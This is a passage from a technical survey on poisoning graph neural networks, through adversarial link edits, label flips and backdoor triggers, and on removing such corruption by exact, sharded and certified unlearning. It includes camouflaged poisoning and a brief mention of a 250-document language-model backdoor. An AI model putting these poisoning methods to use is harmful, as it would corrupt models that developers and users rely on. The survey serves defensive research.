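Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, extended the influence function to graphs. They used a simplified GCN that omits the nonlinearity $\sigma$ between layers. Its loss is convex, so the assumptions behind influence functions hold.

They treat a node whose representation changes from $z_u$ to $z_u'$ as an old training example that leaves and a new one that arrives with the same label. The estimated change in the parameters from removing node $v$ is then

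$$\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\left[\mathbf{1}_{v \in V_L}\nabla\ell(z_v, y_v) + \sum_{u \in V_L \setminus v}\big(\nabla\ell(z_u, y_u) - \nabla\ell(z_u', y_u)\big)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled nodes, $H$ is the Hessian, and $\mathbf{1}_{v \in V_L}$ is 1 if $v$ has a label and 0 otherwise. The first gradient is the familiar one for an independent example. The sum is the extra effect through neighbours, and it is zero for every node whose representation stays the same. Removing an edge leaves only the sum. (The paper prints the first gradient with a minus sign. This appears to be a slip, since removing an example moves the parameters along $+H^{-1}\nabla\ell$.)

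To check the estimates, Chen and colleagues removed nodes and edges one at a time from three citation networks, retrained, and measured the change in loss. The rank correlations between estimated and actual changes ranged from 0.847 to 0.981. On one network, the estimates for edges became less accurate when weight decay was weaker.

A small proportion of edges had most of the influence, which roughly followed a power law. Edges between high-degree nodes had less influence, as the averaging would suggest. Some edges were harmful even in these unpoisoned datasets. Removing the most harmful edges raised test accuracy from 81.0% to 82.0% on Cora and from 71.9% to 73.7% on CiteSeer, another citation network.

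Influence was also unevenly distributed among training nodes. Removing the 15% estimated to be most useful, about 21 of 140 papers, cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.1% to 57.9%, while removing the same number at random only cut it to 80.2%. The gap was much smaller on PubMed, a larger citation network, where accuracy was 75.2% after removing the top-ranked nodes and 77.3% after random removal. The ranking came from the simplified model but still worked on the full GCN, which is useful for a developer who can't compute influence in the full GCN.

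These graphs were clean, and the retraining checks removed one element at a time. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) drops the convexity assumption and reports much more accurate estimates than earlier methods for both added and removed edges. The estimates still become less accurate as more edges are edited at once, much as happened with the five corrupted values in the ten-number example. Estimating influence in very deep networks also remains difficult.

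### Poisoning the links

Zügner and Günnemann tested how much damage an attacker could do just by adding and deleting links. The attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels but nothing about the target model. He trains a substitute model, estimates which single link change would do the most harm after training, makes that change, and repeats the process until he reaches a fixed limit on the number of changes. To avoid detection, he must not isolate any node or noticeably change the distribution of degrees.

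After small changes of this kind, GNNs could perform worse than a simple baseline that ignores the links, even though the links are the reason for using a GNN.

The damage is harder to put into a single number. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that the attack raised misclassification on CiteSeer to over 30% by changing 5% of the links. However, a GCN trained on clean CiteSeer data in Chen and colleagues' experiments already misclassified 29.9% of papers. The data splits may differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the damage is hard to judge from the review's figure without a clean baseline from the same experiment.

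Chen and colleagues restricted the attack to deleting links, which weakens it, and removed 5% of the links. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 73.3% on Cora and from 70.1% to 65.4% on CiteSeer. Choosing the links by estimated influence instead lowered accuracy slightly more on both datasets. On PubMed, where the original attack ran out of memory, removing 1% of links by estimated influence cut accuracy from 79.8% to 69.3%.

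### Poisoning the labels

Node classification often relies on few labels, so each one can strongly affect accuracy. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) tried every possible single label change on a tiny version of the citation network Cora-ML. The worst change cut a GCN's average accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%. A dataset that small exaggerates the effect of one label, but the full graph of 2,810 nodes was also vulnerable to an attack with a 5% budget, or about seven wrong labels.

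When a node has a wrong label, training fits an average over the node's neighbourhood to that label. Nearby nodes have similar averages, so the weights that produce the wrong answer for one node tend to produce it for the others too. Papers on this subject often describe this as wrong labels spreading through message passing, which is slightly misleading.

Lingam and colleagues also found that earlier studies had overstated the damage, by about 9 percentage points on average for the strongest existing attack on Cora-ML. Those studies had not tuned the model's settings on the poisoned data, as a real developer probably would. Trying 20 configurations recovered a good deal of accuracy. The studies had also sampled the same number of labelled nodes from each class, which made the attacks stronger than they were with random samples. Another error made the damage look smaller. The studies gave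 the developer a large validation set with clean labels, which helped her avoid fitting the poison. This was unrealistic, because a developer with 500 clean labels and 140 doubtful ones would train on the clean ones.

Attackers often did more harm when they could swap labels only between two classes. A perfect attacker would do at least as much harm with all the classes available, because it could still choose the same swaps. But real attackers plan with a substitute model, and the attacks that could use every class fitted that substitute too closely. Without tuning, a 15% budget cut accuracy to 59.1% with all classes available and to 65.5% with two, but the two-class attack was stronger after the developer tuned the model.

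Lingam and colleagues prove that random label errors do the most harm to the best possible classifier when they all go to one other class. Suppose 30% of the labels in a class are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over six other classes, each of those classes gets 5% of the labels, against 70% for the right one. If they all go to one class, it gets 30%. Interclass confusion produces this pattern by swapping labels between two classes, so annotators who mix up two topics could do more harm than annotators who make the same number of scattered mistakes.

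*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, October 2026) reports new measurements using two of Lingam and colleagues' attacks. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN, in percent.

| Graph | Clean labels | Two-class, 10% poisoned | Two-class, 30% poisoned | Multi-class, 10% poisoned | Multi-class, 30% poisoned |
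|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.7 | 64.7 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| CiteSeer | 74.1 | 67.2 | 33.2 | 67.4 | 41.0 |
| PubMed | 79.4 | 69.4 | 35.2 | 74.3 | 49.9 |

The two-class attack did more harm on CiteSeer and PubMed, but on Cora-ML the multi-class attack was clearly worse at 30%. Two-class swaps therefore tend to do more harm, but this depends on the graph and perhaps on how carefully the developer tunes the model. An attacker rarely controls 30% of the labels in a real dataset, so the 10% columns are probably more relevant.

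Large graphs may be harder to damage with few wrong labels. On a citation network with about 169,000 nodes, poisoning 10% of the labels with the two-class attack cut accuracy only from 70.9% to 68.4%. But the attacks could not scale to a graph of that size, so the researchers attacked it in pieces. A better attack might do more damage.

Backdoors also work on graphs. The attack in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) leaves the labels correct and trains the model to put any node with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. Deleting the poisoned nodes from the graph after training would not remove the backdoor, because it is in the model's weights and the attacker adds a new trigger at test time.

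Bissessur and colleagues' own defence, CoLAT, relies on homophily. A second network scores how badly each node's label fits its neighbourhood. CoLAT then gives the worst-fitting nodes the label that the classifier rates least likely, and trains the classifier on the result. It repeats the scoring and relabelling throughout training. This makes the classifier less dependent on any particular label, and sometimes restores a correct one by chance. CoLAT raised accuracy from 64.7% to 77.7% when the two-class attack poisoned 10% of Cora-ML's labels, and from 35.2% to 76.4% when it poisoned 30% of PubMed's.

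CoLAT's gains were much smaller on Actor, a graph whose linked nodes often belong to different classes. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 24.4% under the multi-class attack with 10% of labels poisoned, and CoLAT made no real difference under the two-class attack.

CoLAT also doesn't reliably identify which labels were wrong. In one run on Cora-ML with 28 poisoned labels, it restored 10, changed 7 to a different wrong class, and left 11 unchanged. It also changed 13 labels that had been correct. Because CoLAT works during training, a developer who discovers the poisoning afterwards would have to retrain the model to use it.

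## Exact unlearning by retraining all or part of a model

A developer who deletes the corrupted examples she has found and trains again from random parameters gets a model that those examples cannot have affected. *Exact unlearning* is any procedure that achieves the same result, preferably at lower cost. Let $A(D)$ be the model that the training algorithm $A$ returns for dataset $D$, and let $S_f$ be the *identified set*, the corrupted examples that the developer has found and wants to remove. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if

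$$\mathcal{P}\big(U(D, S_f, A(D))\big) = \mathcal{P}\big(A(D \setminus S_f)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the probability distribution over the models that could come out. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) gives the definition in this form, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave nearly the same one in words.

The definition compares distributions because training is random, so an unlearned model and a retrained one will differ even if the unlearning was perfect. Two different datasets can also lead to the same parameters. Exactness is therefore a property of the procedure, and inspecting one set of weights can't establish it. The evidence has to come from the algorithm, and Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that companies could release their code or let auditors examine it.

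Full retraining trivially meets the definition. It is easy to understand and works for any model, but the compute it needs grows with the dataset, and the developer has to repeat it each time she finds another batch of bad data.

### Keeping sums

*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes Cao and Yang's 2015 method, which avoids retraining by placing a small number of sums between the data and the learning algorithm. The algorithm uses only these sums, so deleting an example means subtracting its contribution and recomputing the model from the new totals.

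The ten-number example has this form. The model is the mean, so the developer can store the sum, 20, and the count, 10. To delete the corrupted 11, she subtracts it from the sum, reduces the count by one, and gets $9/9 = 1$. Retraining gives exactly the same result, whereas the influence estimate was 1.1. A simple spam filter that relies only on counts of how often each word has appeared in past spam works in much the same way.

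The method requires an algorithm that fixes which sums it needs before training starts, which gradient descent doesn't do. Each gradient is a sum over examples, but its terms depend on the current parameters, which depend on every earlier step. Subtracting an example from the first sum changes the parameters used to compute the second, so the developer would have to recompute all the later sums, which amounts to retraining. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, skipping this recomputation leaves an error that can grow without limit unless training takes only a few steps.

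Other exact shortcuts also depend on a special kind of model, and most apply to linear regression, support vector machines or k-means clustering (*Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, 2026). *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds one for algorithms that draw a model at random, with a probability that falls as the model's training loss rises. Each training example contributes a factor to that probability, and the method cancels the factors of the deleted examples by adjusting the algorithm's starting distribution and regularisation. However, drawing a large neural network from such a distribution is difficult.

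### SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which changes how deep networks are initially trained so that retraining them takes less computation.

1. Split the training data at random into $S$ *shards*, with each example in only one of them.
2. Split each shard into $R$ *slices*.
3. Train a separate model on each shard. Start with the first slice and save the parameters as a *checkpoint*. Then continue on the first two slices together, save again, and go on until training has covered the whole shard.
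4. To classify a new input, let all $S$ models vote.
5. To delete an example, remove it from its slice, load the last checkpoint from before that slice, and repeat the training from there.

The deleted example cannot have affected that checkpoint or the models for the other shards, and the rest of the training runs as it would have without the example. The result therefore has the same distribution as SISA training on the remaining data, though not the same as training a single model on all of that data. The guarantee doesn't cover how accurate the voting models are.

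Sharding reduces the computation needed for a single deletion by a factor of about $S$. Slicing helps much less. If the example is in the last slice, slicing cuts the work on that shard by a factor of $(R+1)/2$, but on average it saves at most a third of the work, a speed-up of 1.5. This is because the developer must repeat every training stage that included the deleted example, and the later stages take longer since they cover more slices.

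*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee assumes the choice of what to delete doesn't depend on the trained models. A developer who finds poisoned images by examining her model violates this assumption, because the images she deletes, and so the ones that remain, depend on how that training run went. Choosing the shards independently of one another restores a guarantee for such requests. Losing the guarantee probably matters more for privacy than for correcting the model's mistakes.

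### Why scattered corruption defeats sharding

Suppose the developer has found $k$ corrupted examples and the shards are random. One example misses a given shard with probability $1 - 1/S$, so all $k$ of them miss it with probability $(1 - 1/S)^k$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

With 20 shards, the developer must retrain 1 shard for one corrupted example, but on average about 8 for ten and about 18.5 for fifty, which is nearly all of them.

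Bourtoule and colleagues reported speed-ups for 20 shards and 50 slices that are close to the values the formula gives. In each case they deleted about 0.003% of the data. The third column of the table comes from the formula, and the last two columns come from their experiments.

| Dataset | Examples deleted | Shards to retrain (expected) | Speed-up | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
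| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 3.7 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

With 39 deletions across 20 shards, the speed-up would have been small on any dataset, although ImageNet's is sometimes attributed to the difficulty of the task. The loss of accuracy does come from the task, because ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class, which leaves each shard with only 64 per class. The ImageNet figure is for *top-5* accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered 4.37 points of top-5 accuracy on average.

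Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are more than about three deletions per shard, or 60 for 20 shards. That limit is high enough for privacy requests, since they cite evidence that people ask to delete roughly one record in a million. Corrupted records are usually much more common. The language-model backdoor described earlier needed 250 documents, which would almost certainly be spread across all 20 shards. With 1,000 shards, the developer would still expect to retrain about 221 of them, and each model would have learned from only a thousandth of the text.

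A developer could reduce retraining by guessing in advance where the corruption will be. In a simulation with users from three countries, Bourtoule and colleagues grouped the records most likely to be deleted into a few small shards. This reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. The developer could similarly group her data by annotator or website, so that one bad source affects few shards. This wouldn't help against an attacker who spreads poisoned data over many sources.

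She can also start from a model trained on public data and use SISA only when training it further on her own data. With ten shards, this narrowed the accuracy gap on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, to about 4 points. But the guarantee covers only her own data, so retraining shards would not remove the influence of any poison in the public data.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls SISA's overhead prohibitive for large language models, and *Position* (2026) considers exact unlearning rarely attainable for large models in general. With 20 shards, every query has to run through 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text. This is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. At 50 slices per shard, SISA has to store 1,000 checkpoints, which take up 26 terabytes for a model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each.

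### Cutting a graph into shards

SISA relies on training examples being processed independently, but a graph neural network passes messages between connected nodes. To keep a node's influence inside its shard, the developer has to cut every edge between that shard and the others.

On the path A–B–C–D–E, with a corrupted 9 at C, she might put A, B and C in one shard and D and E in another. Cutting the edge between C and D keeps D and E at 0 after two rounds of averaging, instead of 2 and 1.5. When she later deletes C, she only has to retrain the model for the first shard. But the cut would also have kept a correct and useful value at C from reaching D and E.

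Randomly dividing a graph's nodes into $S$ shards cuts nearly all the edges, since two linked nodes land in the same shard with probability $1/S$. With 20 shards, only about 270 of Cora's 5,429 links would survive. *Graph Unlearning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 73.9% with ordinary training to 50.9% with 20 random shards.

GraphEraser instead tries to keep linked or similar nodes in the same shard. Ordinary methods for finding communities in a graph produce very unequal groups; one produced shards of 2 to 113 nodes on Cora. Unequal shards make deletion slower, because a node is most likely to be in a big shard. GraphEraser therefore caps the size of each shard and has two ways of filling them.

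The first method, BLPA, uses only the links. It assigns the nodes to shards at random, then counts how many neighbours each node has in each shard. It sorts the possible moves of nodes between shards by this count and carries them out in order, skipping any move into a full shard. It repeats the counting and moving for up to 30 rounds. The second method, BEKM, uses features as well as links. It trains a GNN on the whole graph and groups nodes whose GNN representations are close together, again capping the size of each shard.

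GraphEraser then trains one GNN per shard. To classify a node, it sends the node, its neighbours and the links among them to every model, so cutting edges stops messages passing along them only during training. A corrupted neighbour left in the input graph can still affect the prediction.

The shard models are not equally good, so GraphEraser learns a weight $\alpha_i$ for each one by minimising the loss of their combined prediction:

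$$\min_\alpha \sum_{w} \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{S} \alpha_i F_i(w),\; y_w\Big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{S} |\alpha_i|$$

Here $F_i(w)$ is shard model $i$'s prediction for node $w$, and the weights add up to 1. Learning the weights on 1,000 nodes, or on 10% of a small graph, works about as well as using all the nodes. If the developer deletes one of the nodes used to learn the weights, she has to learn them again.

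On Cora, a GCN trained on BLPA shards reached 31.9% accuracy with majority voting, 59.0% with plain averaging and 67.6% with learned weights. The best sharding method depended on the type of GNN. BEKM reached 49.3% with the GCN, slightly worse than random shards, but it usually beat BLPA with the other three types. With one of them, it reached 80.1% on Cora, compared with 78.7% for ordinary training.

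Random shards did nearly as well as GraphEraser in many of the tests on three of the five graphs. The likely reason is that cutting edges does little harm when the model gains little from them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a network that ignores edges, and on PubMed it reached 86.8%, while the ordinary GCN reached 74.8%. They suggest that developers make this comparison before deciding how to partition a graph.

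### What GraphEraser's guarantee covers

GraphEraser retrains the affected shard's model from scratch but does not repartition the graph, so the deleted node's neighbours stay in the shards it helped determine. Running the whole procedure on the cleaned graph could give different shards and so a different distribution of models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call GraphEraser approximate, although later papers often list it as exact.

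The remaining influence is probably small for one ordinary node. It could be larger for false links, since an attacker who adds enough of them can move nodes into the wrong shard, and deleting the links afterwards doesn't move the nodes back.

Attempts to detect this influence have given different results. A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to infer from a model's predictions whether a given item was in its training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues scored such attacks on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and got scores between 0.509 and 0.520, almost the same as when they also removed the partition's influence. In *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?*, Jain, Kalvani and colleagues (2026) used a different attack and found that GraphEraser's scores deviated noticeably from 0.5.

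*Inductive Graph Unlearning* (2023) introduces a related method, GUIDE, for *inductive* settings, where the model must also classify nodes that join the graph later, such as new accounts on a social network. Kipf and Welling's GCN was trained in a *transductive* setting, where the graph already contained the test papers. GUIDE also divides the graph into shards, trains on each and combines the results. Jain and colleagues note that the guarantees of both methods require a separate GNN for each shard and fail if one GNN trains on the whole graph.

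They tested both methods after deleting 10% of the training nodes. The table gives accuracy in percent. In Amazon-Ratings and Roman-Empire, linked nodes often belong to different classes.

| Graph | Retrained GCN | GraphEraser | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88 | 85 | 84 |
| CiteSeer | 73 | 76 | 71 |
| Photo (co-purchases) | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 43 | 42 | 23 |
| Roman-Empire | 41 | 34 | 26 |
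| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 60 | 59 | ran out of memory |

GraphEraser performs nearly as well as retraining on most of these graphs, while GUIDE falls much further behind retraining on some of them. The GCN here also performs far better on Cora than the one in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which makes the small gap between GraphEraser and retraining more convincing.

Jain and colleagues also measured *fidelity*, the share of test nodes on which the unlearned and retrained models give the same prediction. It ranged from 60% to 98% for GraphEraser and from 70% to 96% for GUIDE. Low fidelity doesn't show that sharding left any influence of the deleted nodes, because the retrained model was a single GCN instead of a sharded model trained without those nodes. GUIDE's 96% fidelity on Photo also looks inconsistent with its 8-point accuracy difference, since two models that agree on 96%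 of nodes can differ in accuracy by at most 4 points. The two figures must come from different test nodes or different retrained models, unless one of them is a mistake.

Deleting 10% of the nodes at random affects every shard, so sharding saves little retraining at this scale. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 36 times, but only for single deletions, and Jain and colleagues found both methods slower than full retraining when they included preparation time.

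### Projector

Cong and Mahdavi (2023) avoid retraining altogether in *Efficiently Forgetting What You Have Learned in Graph Representation Learning via Projection*. Their method, Projector, requires a *linear GNN*, which has no nonlinear function between layers, like the simplified GCN that Chen, Li and colleagues used. The linear GNN applies a single list of weights $w$ to the averaged features.

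In such a model, every averaged representation is a weighted sum of the original node features $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The gradient of the loss is therefore also a weighted sum of them, plus a multiple of $w$ from weight decay. If $w$ starts in the *span* of the node features (the set of all their weighted sums), for example at zero, it stays there at every training step.

To delete some nodes, Projector replaces $w$ with the closest point in the span of the remaining nodes' features:

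$$w_p = \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{U}} \|v - w\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{U} = \text{span}\{x_i : i \text{ remains}\}$$

Suppose the remaining nodes all have features of the form $(a, 0)$, the deleted node has $(0, 1)$, and $w = (2, 3)$. The projection is $(2, 0)$, so the model no longer uses the second feature, which only the deleted node had. The method works on the original features, so it needs no list of affected neighbours.

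Cong and Mahdavi call this perfect removal, meaning that the new weights are a combination of the remaining nodes' features alone. This differs from exactness. They prove only a limit on how far the new weights can be from the retrained ones, and the coefficients $w_p$ uses to combine the remaining features may still reflect the deleted node.

A small change to the example shows the gap. If the remaining nodes have features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the deleted node has $(1, 1)$, the remaining features span the whole plane. The projection then leaves $w$ unchanged, however much the deleted node had affected it. This is probably normal in large graphs. The ogbn-arxiv network has 169,343 nodes with 128 features each, so the remaining nodes' features almost certainly span all 128 dimensions.

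The formula also doesn't contain the labels, so Projector won't undo the damage from a mislabeled node whose features resemble those of other nodes. It would work better against a backdoor whose trigger is a feature that no clean node has, because deleting all the poisoned nodes would set the weight on that feature to zero. But if even one poisoned node remains and the clean nodes' feature vectors span all the other dimensions, the remaining vectors span the trigger too, and the projection changes nothing.

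In Jain and colleagues' tests, Projector agreed with a retrained copy of its own linear GNN on 98% to 100% of test nodes and matched the copy's accuracy on all six graphs. However, the original model's accuracy before any deletion was also within a point of the copy's on every graph, so leaving the weights unchanged would have been about as accurate. Membership attacks still detected the deleted nodes, as one would expect if the projection had often changed little. Projector's guarantee is weaker than the exact unlearning Jain and colleagues claim for it, and it applies only to this kind of linear model.

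### Does exact removal leave a clean model?

Bourtoule and colleagues did not consider poisoning, because they thought their guarantee was far stricter than the problem required. It is stricter than necessary in that it rules out even harmless traces of the deleted data in the parameters. But exact unlearning can also fall far short of what the developer needs, because it produces only the model that the remaining data would have produced, and those data may still be corrupted.

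This happens whenever she has found only part of the corruption. In the version of the ten-number example with five corrupted values, exactly removing three of them gives a mean of $27/7$, or about 3.86, instead of 1. For real backdoors, *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that full retraining without the identified poison healed only 40.68% of the poisoning, because the new model learned the trigger again from the undiscovered samples.

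Exact removal can also make a model worse. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced *camouflaged poisoning*, in which an attacker adds a few crafted points to the training data that together have almost no effect on the model's predictions. The attacker then asks the developer to delete some of them, as a privacy law might entitle the attacker to do. Once they are deleted, the remaining points cause the model to misclassify an input the attacker has chosen. The attack worked on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10, with every image correctly labelled.

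An average illustrates how this is possible. If 11 and $-9$ are added to nine values that average 1, the mean is still 1. Exact deletion of the $-9$ then raises the mean to 2, which releases the attack because the $-9$ had been offsetting the 11.

A developer could make the same mistake without any request if she found the camouflage points but missed the poison. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists possible defences against malicious requests. One is to check that the points named in a request were in the training data, but camouflage points would pass because the attacker did put them there. Another is to monitor the model for anomalies during unlearning, which is more promising, though a change in the prediction for a single image is easy to miss. Using an approximate method doesn't in itself avoid either problem, because a method reproduces more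 of retraining's failures as it gets closer to retraining.

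## Approximate unlearning with a proven bound

Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model and the retrained model to have the same probability distribution. *Certified removal* lets the two distributions differ, but only by a proven amount. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined it with two numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Let $T$ be any set of possible models, such as all those in which a backdoor still works. An unlearning procedure $U$ gives $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if, for every such set,

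$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(A(D \setminus S_f) \in T) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P(A(D \setminus S_f) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(U \in T) + \delta$$

where $P(U \in T)$ is the chance that the unlearned model belongs to $T$, and $A(D \setminus S_f)$ is the retrained model.

With $\epsilon = 1$, the factor $e^\epsilon$ is about 2.72. If retraining leaves a working backdoor in 1% of runs, certified removal does so in at most about 2.7% of runs, plus $\delta$, which researchers often set to one in ten thousand. Setting both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives exact unlearning. As $\epsilon$ grows, the bound quickly becomes too loose to mean much. With $\epsilon = 5$, the same 1% could become 99%.

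The definition comes from *differential privacy*, a property of training procedures whose output distribution barely changes when any single example is added or removed. A differentially private model needs no unlearning because it never depends much on any one example, but it usually loses a lot of accuracy. Certified removal lets the model learn from each example normally and carries out a removal only when someone requests it.

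### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues' method applies to linear classifiers with a convex loss, mainly logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. Training minimises

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $w$ are the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights and $\Delta$ the gradient, at $w^*$, of the part of the loss that the removed examples contributed, including their share of the weight decay. The update is

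$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data only. The influence estimate has almost the same form, but its Hessian still includes the removed examples.

In the ten-number example, the fit is 2 and the corrupted 11 has gradient $-9$. Each of the nine remaining values adds 1 to the Hessian, so the Newton step gives $2 - 9/9 = 1$, exactly the retrained result. With five corrupted values, it gives $6 - 25/5 = 1$, whereas the influence estimate was 3.5. The step is exact because the loss is quadratic. Its slope changes at a constant rate, given by the Hessian, so a single step reaches the point where the slope is zero. Guo and colleagues point out that the step is exact for all least-squares regression.

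Logistic loss isn't quadratic, so the Newton step lands slightly away from the retrained weights. Suppose a logistic regression without weight decay estimates only the share of stop signs, without using the photographs. Five of its ten labels are "stop" and the rest are "other", so it outputs 50%. The developer finds that two of the "other" labels are wrong and removes both photographs. Retraining on the remaining eight gives 62.5%, and the Newton step gives 62.2%. The slope of the remaining loss at the new weight is $-0.02$ instead of zero. If she removes four wrong "other" labels, retraining gives 83.3%, the Newton step gives 79.1%, and the slope is $-0.25$, about twelve times as large.

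### Noise and the removal budget

This *leftover gradient* is zero only if the update has reached the retrained weights. Its direction may reveal something about the removed example, so Guo and colleagues hide it with noise. They add a term $b^\top w$ to the training loss, where $b$ is a list of random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$.

If the leftover gradient is $u$, then $w^-$ exactly minimizes the loss with noise $b - u$ instead of $b$, so retraining would have returned the same weights if it had drawn $b - u$. When $u$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two draws are almost equally likely, so nobody can reliably tell whether the weights came from the update or from retraining.

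The developer doesn't need to retrain to find out how large $u$ might be. Writing $s$ for the step $H^{-1}\Delta$ and $X$ for the table of remaining features, Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\|u\| \le \gamma\, \|X\|\, \|s\|\, \|Xs\|$$

where $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change, and is 1/4 for logistic regression. The complete procedure is as follows.

1. Draw the noise $b$, train on the noisy loss, and set a running total to zero.
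2. When a removal request arrives, compute the Newton step.
3. Compute the bound above and add it to the running total.
4. If the total is still below the *removal budget*, $\sigma\epsilon / \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, apply the step.
5. Otherwise, retrain on the remaining data with fresh noise and reset the total.

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the budget is about $\sigma/4.4$. Guo and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit that can be found without computing on the data. For logistic regression, it is $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$ per removal. With 10,001 examples, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 10$, the limit is 1 and the budget is 2.3, so the developer could remove two examples before retraining. The bound computed from the data is much tighter. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) used the same $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten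 3s from 8s, which handled about 1,640 ordinary removals before it needed retraining.

More noise and stronger weight decay allow more removals but make the model less accurate. Guo and colleagues trained a scene classifier on features from an existing image network and found that supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for training. As with SISA on top of a public model, the guarantee did not cover the data used to train the existing network.

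Some examples also use much more of the budget than others. The handwritten digits that required the largest updates were oddly shaped, and typical 3s and 8s required the smallest. Mislabelled examples probably require large updates too, because their gradients are typically large. Removing a batch together is faster than removing its examples one by one, but the worst-case limit then grows with the square of the batch size instead of in proportion to it.

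### Does a developer correcting errors need the noise?

Guo and colleagues use an example to show why even small traces of deleted data matter for privacy. Suppose each person's record has a feature that no other record has. A model trained without that record gives the feature a weight of exactly zero, so a weight slightly above zero reveals that the record was once there. Such a trace is harmless for a planted trigger, because a trigger with a weight close to zero won't change any predictions. They also say that getting close to the best parameters is enough when the aim is to correct mislabelled data.

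A developer in this position could leave out the noise and still use the bound. Weight decay gives the loss a curvature of at least $\lambda n'$ in every direction, where $n'$ is the number of remaining examples, so the updated weights are within $\|u\|/(\lambda n')$ of the retrained ones. This limits the error of the correction but does not certify removal. It also works on a model trained in the ordinary way, whereas Guo and colleagues' certificate requires noise from the start, which few developers will have added in case they later discover corrupted data.

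### Gradient steps and deep networks

Inverting a Hessian takes a lot of computation when a model has many weights. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2021) instead use *perturbed gradient descent*, which takes ordinary gradient steps on the remaining data and adds noise to hide the error that is left. On a strongly convex loss, each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by at least a fixed factor, so a known number of steps brings the weights within a known distance of the retrained ones. According to Marchant and colleagues, Neel and colleagues require a bound on the loss of accuracy that doesn't grow with the number of deletion requests, and computation that grows at most logarithmically with that number.

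Sekhari and colleagues (2021) studied how well models perform on new data after certified unlearning. Marchant and colleagues note that neither paper tested its method in experiments and that both rely on limits that don't depend on the data, like the one above that allowed only two removals.

All these proofs require the loss to have a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many, so a leftover gradient of zero shows only that the weights are at some flat point, which retraining might never reach. Yi and Wei (2024), in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, add that even approximating the best fit of a two-layer network is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient method is known. They conclude that certified unlearning for nonlinear models "remains elusive".

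Researchers are still trying to prove unlearning guarantees for deep neural networks. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) cites a 2024 conference paper, *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. Any such guarantee has to account for the loss function's many minima, for example by restricting how far training can move the weights, so its assumptions matter as much as its values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

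The other option is to certify only the last, linear layer and train the rest of the network with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues did this on photographs of house numbers. At $\epsilon \approx 0.1$ the combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

### Certified removal from graphs

*Certified Graph Unlearning* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2022) extended the method to linear GNNs. The loss is still convex with $K$ layers of averaging followed by logistic regression. Deleting a node changes its neighbours' averages, so $\Delta$ becomes the difference between the gradients on the old and new graphs. The noise, the budget and the retraining work as before.

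They cover three kinds of removal, which suit different kinds of corruption. The developer can erase a node's features and label but keep its links, delete a false link, or delete the whole node. The worst-case limit on the leftover gradient depends on different things in each case:

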